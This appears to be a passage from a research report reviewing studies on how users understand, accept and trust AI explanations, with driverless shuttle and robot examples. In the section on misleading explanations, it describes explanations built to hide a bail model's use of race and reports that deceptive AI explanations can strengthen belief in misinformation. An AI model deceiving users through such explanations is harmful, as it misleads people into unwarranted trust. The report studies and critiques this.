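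*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for this objection. The researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how it worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm ranked posts by a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would themselves, even if it was built on a language model. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance, even for some algorithms that merely counted words. Popowski and colleagues see this as a way to design complex systems that people can predict. It also means that users who score well on a prediction test after reading an explanation may have learned nothing from it.

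Participants may answer correctly without using the explanation. A comparison group that receives no explanation solves part of this problem, because researchers can then credit the explanation with only the difference between the groups. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the problem returns in another form when language models replace human participants, because the models can work out the answer without the explanation.

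A user who draws on the explanation can still predict correctly for the wrong reason. Baer and colleagues found that some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it had used. New situations can expose such mistakes if the true rule and other plausible rules predict different answers. We could ask the daily passenger about a dry night by the school, or a wet night on a road without one. If she has only memorised where the shuttle stops, she will probably get some of these wrong.

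Asking people to state the rule is a useful addition, but it can't replace asking them to predict what the system will do. The grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after studying its moves, although the researchers struggled to put some of the concepts into words. A test that required a verbal explanation might have missed what the grandmasters had learned.

How much a user needs to know beyond the output depends on what she wants to do. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of the shuttle mainly needs to predict whether it will brake. CK, who was refused a phone contract in Austria, could have predicted that the same company would refuse her again, but this would not have helped her contest the decision. A better test for her would be whether she could say which of her data had counted against her and what change would have reversed the refusal.

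## When do users accept an explanation, and is their trust then warranted?

A passenger can understand an explanation and still not believe it. She is told, correctly, that the shuttle stopped because the road was wet, it was dark and a school was nearby. She could use this to predict when it will stop again, but she thinks the operator is covering up a fault. Another passenger believes every announcement, including the wrong ones. A study that only counted how many people believed the announcements would miss both mistakes.

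### Fit with what people already believe

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1989 that people judge an explanation by how well it fits with everything else they accept. In his theory of explanatory coherence, a hypothesis gains support from the facts it explains. It loses support if it contradicts an accepted belief, if a rival explains the same facts, or if it needs many extra assumptions. The suspicious passenger is choosing between the braking rule and a broken sensor. If the shuttle also stopped on an empty street one dry afternoon last week, a broken sensor would explain both stops, while the rule would explain only one. She would then have a good reason to reject the braking rule, even though it is the true explanation.

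*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a more precise account. People start by assuming that an AI system decides as they would. They then compare its explanation with the one they expected, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this explanation if the belief is true) / (chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose the passenger thinks there is a 20% chance that the shuttle is working, which is odds of 1 to 4. If she considers the announcement three times as likely from a working shuttle as from a faulty one, the odds become 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. She is much more confident in the shuttle than before but still thinks it is probably faulty. A passenger who started at 80% would end at 92% after hearing the same announcement.

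People who know little about a subject have fewer beliefs that an explanation could contradict. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites research in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge.

### Met and unmet expectations

For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Laura Spillner and three colleagues at the University of Bremen asked people online to predict whether Portuguese university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They analysed the answers of 283 participants, who each judged 15 students. For each student, participants made a first prediction from the student's grades and background, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group got no explanation, while the other three saw which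 facts had mattered most, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took about half as long to make their final choice. To check attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the text and bar-chart explanations. Although these participants had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% of them missed the instruction. All of them had already picked the answer the AI suggested, so they had little reason to read on.

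When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting conveyed the same kind of information but made no clear difference, so acceptance may depend on an explanation's form as well as its content. However, the text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round, in which a different AI made the suggestions, and this could account for some of the difference.

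*Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), by Yuan Sun, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which a fictitious dating site promised 227 single Americans five "top picks" each. The site then showed them two, five or ten, with a detailed explanation, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations raised trust and people's sense that they understood the system when the site showed more or fewer matches than promised. Brief ones worked better when it showed exactly five. According to Penn State's press release, *To explain or not?*, however, a simple explanation was enough when the site showed ten. Each of the nine combinations had only about 25 people, which is a small sample for such fine distinctions.

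The researchers had also fixed the number of matches in advance, so any explanation that attributed the number to a matching algorithm was false. Explanations still raised people's trust in the site.

### The source and the stakes

Some people base their trust in a system on who made it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation hardly affected their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a for-profit company.

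An explanation can itself make a system look competent. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is trustworthy, whatever the explanation contains.

There is less evidence about how stakes affect users. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, some people said they would not waste time on an explanation if the AI gave the answer they expected. Others still wanted one because they would have to act on the answer. One wanted reasons ready in case somebody complained about the price of a house, and another wanted to know which health records had raised a predicted risk of diabetes.

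A 1978 experiment suggests that the stakes also affect how good a reason has to be for people to accept it. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, although it added nothing to the request. For a longer job, it worked no better than giving no reason.

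### Accepting an empty explanation

Researchers call an empty explanation placebic. In a small laboratory study in 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a program that gave nutrition advice and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, with faithful, random or no explanations. Neither kind of explanation raised people's reported trust in any of the classifiers, and explanations made no difference for the one that was nearly always wrong. Apparently, an empty explanation can't make users trust a system if they can see its failures for themselves.

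### Accepting a misleading explanation

Users often can't see a system's faults, and an explanation can hide them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this with a model for bail decisions that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should use. The students most wanted it to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model from if-then rules that did the reverse, and its predictions were right about 83% of the time.

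They also generated three explanations, each a different set of rules that imitated the model. All three had high fidelity, meaning they gave the same answer as the model in 97% to 99% of cases. Each of 41 students then saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Would trust the model |
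|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

All the students judged the same model. Only about ten saw each version, so one answer could shift a figure by ten points, but the gap between 10% and 70% is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers had even warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

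Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads users to trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one. They prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, meaning that the explanation's outputs match the model's in every case. Suppose two facts about defendants always coincide in the records. If the model uses one fact and the explanation names the other, their outputs will still match, but the explanation won't be faithful to how the model decides.

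The study used the judgement of the students who saw the actual rules as its standard of trustworthiness. It therefore shows that explanations can reverse an informed opinion of a model, but not that the model's predictions would have done harm. In a follow-up, six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

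### When the error is there to find

The law students who saw a misleading explanation could not detect the problem from the explanation alone. Participants in an experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues had a better chance of detecting errors. The 218 participants rated six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores, three of which were accurate and three 40% too low. Half of them also saw a bar chart of how the applicant's experience, education, grades and skills had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was also wrong. One chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV described fluent English.

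The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake. Instead, participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants without them, though the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Participants with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher (3.04 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale). When the scores were accurate, the charts made no difference to how closely people followed them. Participants, even those with charts, corrected for much of the error, since their ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones.

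Professionals make similar mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They welcomed the explanations but did not accept the AI's recommendations any more often, and the study concludes that the explanations served as a "reassurance cue".

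Explanations can do more damage if someone intends to deceive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such systems can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

### Rejecting a faithful explanation

People also reject good explanations. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) calls an explanation counterintuitive if it contradicts what an expert user already knows, and notes that even a faithful explanation can do this. The problem is probably common, because people mostly ask for explanations when an output already looks strange. But the contradiction can also reveal a fault in the system, as it did with the shuttle's moisture sensor.

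In the 2019 comparison of classifiers, even faithful explanations lowered trust in the classifier that was right 97% of the time. The paper suggests that people expected humanlike reasons, while the explanations reflected statistical patterns. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of a trustworthy program also produced less trust than no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which covered only why the program did one thing rather than another, produced more trust, although participants did not consistently prefer them.

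Trust can fall without anyone rejecting the explanation, and people's preferences are a poor guide to an explanation's accuracy. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which the explanations people liked least were correct but incomplete.

### Do explanations raise trust on average?

Atf and Lewis tried to settle this by combining earlier results. They searched three databases for research published between 2017 and 2024 and found 1,305 entries, from which 90 studies met their criteria. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), though the paper gives it as 0.194 elsewhere. They call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak by the scale they cite. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability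 are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

Results also varied between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of this variation reflects real differences, not chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38 in most settings. Individual experiments also vary. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), rules, pictures and text all raised people's reported trust, whereas full explanations lowered it in the study of BDI agents.

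A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously. The 90 studies covered subjects from data governance to interface design, and they measured trust in different ways, mostly by questionnaire. The analysis mostly covers systems other than generative AI, so it is a poor guide to chatbots. Most importantly, it doesn't distinguish trust in reliable systems from trust in unreliable ones.

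### More trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a user and an AI system disagree about 100 yes/no questions, and the AI is right about 40 of them. The user has to decide each time whether to follow the AI's answer.

| User | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 30% | 30% | 54 |
| High trust | 70% | 70% | 46 |
| Calibrated trust | 70% | 30% | 70 |

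If an explanation makes the first user behave like the second, trust more than doubles and the user gives eight more wrong answers. The third user does best, although she follows the AI less often than the second. An explanation improves calibration if it widens the gap between the first two columns, and average trust doesn't measure this gap.

In the Bremen study, participants switched to the AI's answer in 48% of disagreements when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who received text explanations, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%. The text made them much more willing to follow the AI but hardly any better at telling when they should. People with experience of AI who received text did better than this group, at 51.1% and 36.9%. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

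Some explanations improve people's choices. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system, so researchers need to observe such choices as well as ask about trust.

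### Confidence scores in breast cancer diagnosis

A system can also help users calibrate their trust by telling them how likely it is to be right. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone and then ten more at each of four stages:

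1. The AI suggested a diagnosis.
2. It also gave a probability for each of the three diagnoses.
3. It also marked where it suspected a tumour.
4. It also showed which parts of the marked area it was more or less confident about.

The AI was right about 81% of the time. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the changes. The additional detail did not significantly change how demanding they found the task, but they reported more stress at the third stage than at the first.

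The trust results concern the probabilities, not the four levels of explanation. When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted its suggestion 0.16 points less on a five-point scale than when they saw no probability. They also agreed with it less and took longer. Their lower trust was well calibrated if the AI was wrong more often on those images, but the published results don't show whether it was. When the probability was 90% or more, trust did not rise significantly, although the abstract reports a substantial increase.

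Rezaeian and colleagues conclude from a 1.5-percentage-point fall in diagnostic accuracy that high probabilities caused overreliance. Their figures probably contain a mistake. They report this fall as statistically significant and an 8.7-point fall with low probabilities as far from significant, yet in their other three analyses the estimates for high and low probabilities are about equally precise. If the two falls were swapped, high probabilities reduced accuracy by 8.7 points. If the significance values were swapped instead, high probabilities had no detectable effect.

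### Should acceptance count?

One objection to including acceptance in this report's definition of explainability is that developers can then make a system more explainable just by making its explanations more persuasive. In the bail study, 88% of the students who saw the third explanation trusted the model. Requiring accuracy as well as acceptance rules out that explanation, but a developer could still present an accurate explanation confidently and win over people who would have believed any explanation.

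Leaving acceptance out also has a drawback, because the shuttle's operator could then give an accurate explanation that every passenger understood but none believed, and still call the shuttle explainable. A passenger who thinks the announcement is a cover story may pull the emergency handle as if she had heard nothing.

One reply is to count acceptance only when it rests on accurate content that the user could have rejected. Researchers can test this by giving some people a true explanation and others a false one:

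discrimination = share who accept the true explanation − share who accept the false one

Persuasion that works equally well for both does not raise this score, nor does a placebic explanation. The Bremen researchers accidentally ran a rough test of this kind when they hid an instruction in an explanation. Most participants would evidently have accepted almost any text in place of the explanation.

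The students who saw the third bail explanation could not have rejected it for the right reason, because nothing in it revealed that the model used race. The six who could ask further questions were able to find out. To reject a false explanation, a user needs evidence from outside it, which she can find herself or get from someone she relies on. Transparency makes this evidence available. Atf and Lewis draw a related distinction between trust enforcement, which builds trust by presenting selected facts, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the relevant facts and lets them decide.

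A harder case is the passenger who distrusts all driverless vehicles and rejects true and false explanations alike. By the definition used here, her distrust makes the shuttle unexplainable to her, however good the explanation is. This is acceptable for a definition that depends on the user, but penalising the operator for it would be unfair. A regulator could instead ask whether passengers had what they needed to judge the explanation, and let them decide whether to accept it.

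### Is a good track record enough?

People trust many things that nobody has explained to them. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. They want experts to verify AI systems similarly, instead of giving end users explanations that may mislead them. Truong and colleagues also expect trust to replace explanation where explaining is too difficult.

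In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) sets out the philosophical case for this view before arguing against it. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors are justified in believing the results of a reliable process. Their idea of reliability includes expert knowledge, so a program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would not count as reliable, however well it did in tests. London argues that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable harms the patients whose diseases that system misses. Krishnan adds that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, which might well have exposed discrimination by the bail model without any explanation.

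Buijsman first argues that an AI system's accuracy isn't the accuracy of the final decision, because a person usually comes between the system's output and the decision. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without the AI, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the AI's. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates and did worse with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because the better system led them to put in less effort.

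These results show that a track record isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that common types of explanation have brought little or no improvement, which he attributes to their failure to make the systems understandable. Recruiters who have stopped paying attention may not read an explanation either. Buijsman's best evidence that explanations can help is a study of people solving puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers kept relying on it after it became less accurate, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk. He also cites studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance.

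His second answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on explanations improving anyone's accuracy. People need reasons so that they can contest decisions, correct mistakes and plan their lives. If a credit model were right 95% of the time, CK still couldn't know from that record whether her case was among the 5% it got wrong.

In Buijsman's view, high-stakes decisions have to be explainable, but an opaque AI system can contribute to them if a person can justify the result without referring to the system. He describes a health insurer whose AI automatically approves strong claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the employee who assessed it.

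This works less well in another of his examples, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and an AI examined each mammogram independently. If either suspected cancer, the patient went to hospital for more tests. Screening became more sensitive and took less work, and doctors could explain the eventual diagnosis from the tests. But if only the AI had flagged a mammogram, nobody could tell the patient why she had to come back, except that the system had a good record.

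## How do explanations fail in robots and driverless vehicles?

When a driverless shuttle brakes on an empty street, it has only a few seconds to explain why to a passenger who may be frightened, on the phone or holding on to a child. A hospital that calls a patient back for more tests has time to find an explanation she can follow. The passenger can also compare the explanation with what she sees, because almost anyone can look through a windscreen and tell whether a cyclist is crossing, whereas few patients can judge whether an AI system has read a mammogram correctly. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that such machines must be safe and that people must also see that they are.

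### Explanations that come too late or distract

If the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in 1.2 seconds. The announcement "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three seconds at 150 words a minute. If it starts when the brakes do, the shuttle has stopped before the passenger hears the reason.

A driverless car's explanation may have little effect on trust if it comes after the car has acted. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan and his colleagues found that explanations raised trust only if they came beforehand, according to DBusiness' *Report: Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review of the field by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), still lists timely explanations among the goals for future research.

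An experiment with a robot suggests the same. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that was taught to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. The robot combined a planner, which had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, with a neural network that chose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The researchers showed 150 people videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos, while four others also got an explanation. Everyone rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle, then predicted its next actions in new videos without explanations.

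| Explanation | Trust, compared with no explanation | Predictions, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Live diagram of the plan | Higher | Better |
| Live picture of the forces | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both live displays | Higher | Better |
| Written summary afterwards | No clear difference | Better |

People who read the summary learned something about the robot but did not trust it more. The summary was also less detailed than the diagram, so its timing may not be the only reason trust did not increase. All the groups had seen one success and one failure, so higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

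Showing people the forces live did not detectably increase their trust, although the robot depended on those forces. For one bottle, which opens only if the robot pinches the lid at particular points, the neural network alone did better than the planner alone. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that increase trust most need not be the parts that contribute most to its performance. The mismatch is limited, because the robot did best when it used both components, and the display that combined them got the highest trust ratings.

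An early message can distract people, especially if they still have to drive. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. Some heard "Car is braking", some "Obstacle ahead", some both in one sentence, and some nothing.

The researchers compared the groups on six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a difference on only one. Students who heard "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suspect that announcing only the action encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car, but they did not test this.

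They also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, perhaps because it gave them too much to process at once. Their figures cast doubt on this, because they define a higher score as a more positive feeling but report the highest score for the combined message. The evidence is clearer that drivers liked hearing a reason, since those who heard one rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable.

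### Explanations that are too specific or too vague

The amount of detail in an explanation matters for passengers too. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested this with 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. They use "transparency" to mean how specific an explanation is, not access to the system. Each person took three rides of about four minutes through a simulated city while a voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting.

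On one ride, the announcements were abstract, using "road user" for pedestrians, "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van, and "traffic sign" for traffic lights. The other two rides had specific announcements, such as "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", which revealed any mistakes in what the car had recognised. On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 announcements was wrong because the car mistook another car for a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the car mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist and a green traffic light for one that was switched off.

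The researchers had added the mistakes artificially, and none of them affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Afterwards, participants rated how safe and how anxious they had felt, and how much they had wanted to take control, which the simulator did not let them do. The averages, on seven-point scales, were:

| Ride | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take control |
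|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when half the specific announcements were wrong than when only one was. They also pressed a button to signal confusion, anxiety or feeling unsafe three times as often. Their wish to take control did not differ significantly between these two rides. Omeiza and colleagues report that it was significantly stronger on the ride with many mistakes than on the abstract ride, but they seem to have left out their usual correction for multiple comparisons, which would make the result borderline.

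The researchers had expected abstract announcements to make passengers feel safer by hiding the car's mistakes. The results did not support this. Average felt safety on the abstract ride was almost the same as on the specific ride with one mistake, and it did not differ significantly from either of the other rides. The paper's summary nevertheless reports that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety.

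After the ride with many mistakes, 25 of the 39 participants said the explanations were implausible. One had wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions.

Whether passengers' alarm at a car's announcements counts as a failure depends on what the car got wrong. Confusing a car with a van seldom matters, and an announcement that reveals the mistake may worry passengers for nothing. But pedestrians and cyclists move differently, and a car that misidentifies half of what it encounters could be dangerous even if it has driven well for four minutes, so it is reasonable for a passenger to feel less safe after hearing such announcements.

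Vague announcements can hide a car's mistakes from its passenger. She hears "Vehicle ahead" whether the car has recognised a motorbike or mistaken it for a van, so she can't adjust her trust to how well the car identifies objects. One participant said that general explanations made it feel as if the car had "a better understanding of the surroundings", but six called them unintelligible, and one wanted to hear whether the traffic light was red or green. The researchers did not fix the number of hidden mistakes on the ride with general explanations, so the study can't show how safe people would feel in a car that hid many.

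### Answering a question the user did not ask

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) includes the example of a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The driver wants to know why she couldn't stay on. The system rerouted her because it had received a traffic message about an accident on that stretch.

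A user who asks why the system chose this route instead of that one is asking a contrastive question. Researchers call the alternative in such a question the foil. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff tested explanations designed for these questions. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program with explicit beliefs about the world, desires (the goals it pursues) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Its goals and plans form a branching tree, so its reasoning is readable by design.

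Suppose an office robot can get coffee from the kitchen, from a colleague called Ann or from a shop. It fetches its own staff card to use in the kitchen. A full explanation of this action has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A colleague's card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

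If someone asks why the robot took its own card instead of a colleague's, the program finds where the two options separate in the tree and discards the reasons that don't bear on the choice. The two remaining reasons are that the robot had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, once full explanations had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length even as the full ones grew longer.

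Winikoff then recruited people online to read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. He analysed 104 responses. Median trust, on a five-point scale, was:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

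(One passage of the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations.) Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither type differed significantly from no explanation. The lower trust with full explanations than with none, noted in the previous section, may therefore be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that full explanations reduced confidence in the machine's actions. In two of the six scenarios, people who read them were less likely than people who read no explanation to believe that the machine had acted correctly.

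The evidence on understanding is weak. People who read contrastive explanations rated their own understanding higher than people who read full explanations in only one scenario. With six independent tests, at least one result like this would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Because Winikoff did not ask the group without explanations about understanding, or ask anyone to predict what the machines would do, the study can't show whether either type of explanation helped people understand.

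In two scenarios, people preferred the full explanation, and the contrastive one seems to have answered the wrong question. The drone was supposed to guide a rescue worker but flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it flew there "instead of charging the battery" because it was not at the station. Readers probably wondered why it was not guiding the worker, and only the full explanation included the obvious answer, that its battery was low.

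Similarly, the robot's explanation for flipping a pancake was "because I have a spatula". The tree contained all the relevant reasons, but the program selected from them to answer why the robot didn't toss the pancake in the air, a question few people were likely to ask. It therefore left out the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff recommends making sure that the foil matches the user's expectation, for instance by letting the user name it.

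### Contradicting what the passenger sees

The wrong announcements in the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues were faithful, because they reported what the car had mistakenly recognised. An explanation can also be wrong when the car has recognised everything correctly. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested explanation errors with 232 people, who watched short videos of a simulated car. Each person saw nine scenes, such as the car slowing for a pedestrian, in three versions. One version had an accurate explanation, one described the action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and one got both wrong.

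As the errors in the car's explanations became worse, people were less comfortable relying on it, less willing to let it drive, less satisfied with the explanations and less confident in its driving ability, even though it drove identically in all three versions. Errors had a larger effect in scenes that people considered more harmful. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that the pattern was very consistent across scenes, and that even with accurate explanations, people's comfort in relying on the car was only moderate to low.

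The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Participants saw each scene with both correct and incorrect explanations, which would have made the errors easier to notice than on a single ride. Their average age was also only 23.6, and many were probably students, since the researchers recruited partly through a university participant pool.

In earlier experiments on job applicants and medical diagnosis, people often failed to notice faulty explanations. Passengers in a driverless shuttle can notice them more easily because they can see the road, but they can't tell what caused the error. If the shuttle announces a cyclist and the passenger sees a pedestrian, the shuttle may have misidentified the person, which is a reason to worry about its driving. Or it may have identified the person correctly, and a separate program may have chosen the wrong word. An engineer could find out from the logs,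 but the passenger doesn't have them, so it is sensible to doubt the shuttle's driving as a precaution.

### Explaining a fault that happens again

Explaining a fault honestly draws attention to it but does not fix it. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues asked 120 people to each order food from a robot waiter three times. The robot's speech recognition often failed. With one group, the robot apologised and repeated its question. With another, it also reported what it had misheard. With a third, it began each conversation by saying what it could do and warning that it might misunderstand.

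The researchers analysed the answers that 113 participants gave after their first conversation. The trust scale has seven points and the others have five.

| Robot's approach | Enjoyment | Ease of use | Would use it again | Trust in its performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 3.34 | 3.74 | 3.48 | 4.59 |
| Reports what it misheard | 3.49 | 3.88 | 3.69 | 4.74 |
| States capabilities first | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.83 |

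People who heard about the robot's capabilities first enjoyed the conversation more than the apology group did and were more willing to use the robot again. The willingness result is less certain because its published test statistic is too small to be significant. The groups did not differ significantly on ease of use or trust.

Reporting each fault brought no significant improvement over apologising. This may be partly bad luck, since in a sample of ten conversations from each group, the fault-report group had seven misunderstandings and the apology group had three. But the reports may also have made the faults more noticeable. When one customer asked the robot to be quick, the speech recognition added the words "find 500". The robot understood the request but still asked the customer to explain the extra words.

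The early warning did seem to help people understand what had gone wrong. In the lowest-rated conversations, people in the warning group repeated themselves when the robot did not respond, often with visible frustration. People in the apology group seemed confused and just waited.

Reimann and colleagues did not vary how often a fault recurred after an explanation, so their study is only indirect evidence of the effect of repetition. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found that the initial effect of an explanation on trust faded over repeated trials, until people who had received one trusted the robot no more or less than people who had not. The researchers detected these changes by giving participants a second task to do while they supervised the robot. Participants' survey answers did not reveal them. A passenger who has repeatedly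 been told that the shuttle's moisture sensor is faulty would presumably prefer a repair to another explanation.

### Evidence from real traffic

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, videos and written descriptions. Very few studies have compared explanations by testing them on real passengers on real roads. In one, Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, took 36 people on rides of about eight minutes in a driverless shuttle. The shuttle ran in ordinary traffic in a 30 km/h zone in Germany, with a safety operator on board as the law requires. Half the passengers could see a display of its driving data.

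Passengers with the display found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the display improved understanding of the shuttle's actions, but they did not test this. The groups' ratings of trust, safety and transparency did not differ significantly, though a study with 18 people in each group could have missed a moderate effect. A display can also show driving data without giving reasons for the shuttle's actions. The paper covers seven other studies, mostly about ways to measure people's feelings, for example from their breathing or voice, and none of them compared explanations.

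In other recent studies, researchers asked people what they want. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports that users consider explainability a core requirement. It recommends explaining the car's actions, announcing them in advance and reassuring users emotionally, but users' preferences don't show which explanations work. Even research on passengers' questions often relies on recordings. For example, *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) used 30-second videos filmed from inside vehicles.

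Some simulator results probably apply on real roads. In either setting, a passenger who sees a pedestrian but is told about a cyclist can spot the contradiction, and a long announcement takes the same time to hear. The size of the effects is much less certain. Real passengers may be more alarmed by signs of a fault because, unlike people in a simulator, they could be physically hurt. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator differed considerably from real driving. It imitated braking with a sound and resistance in the pedal, whereas a real passenger feels the vehicle slow down and may react before any announcement begins.

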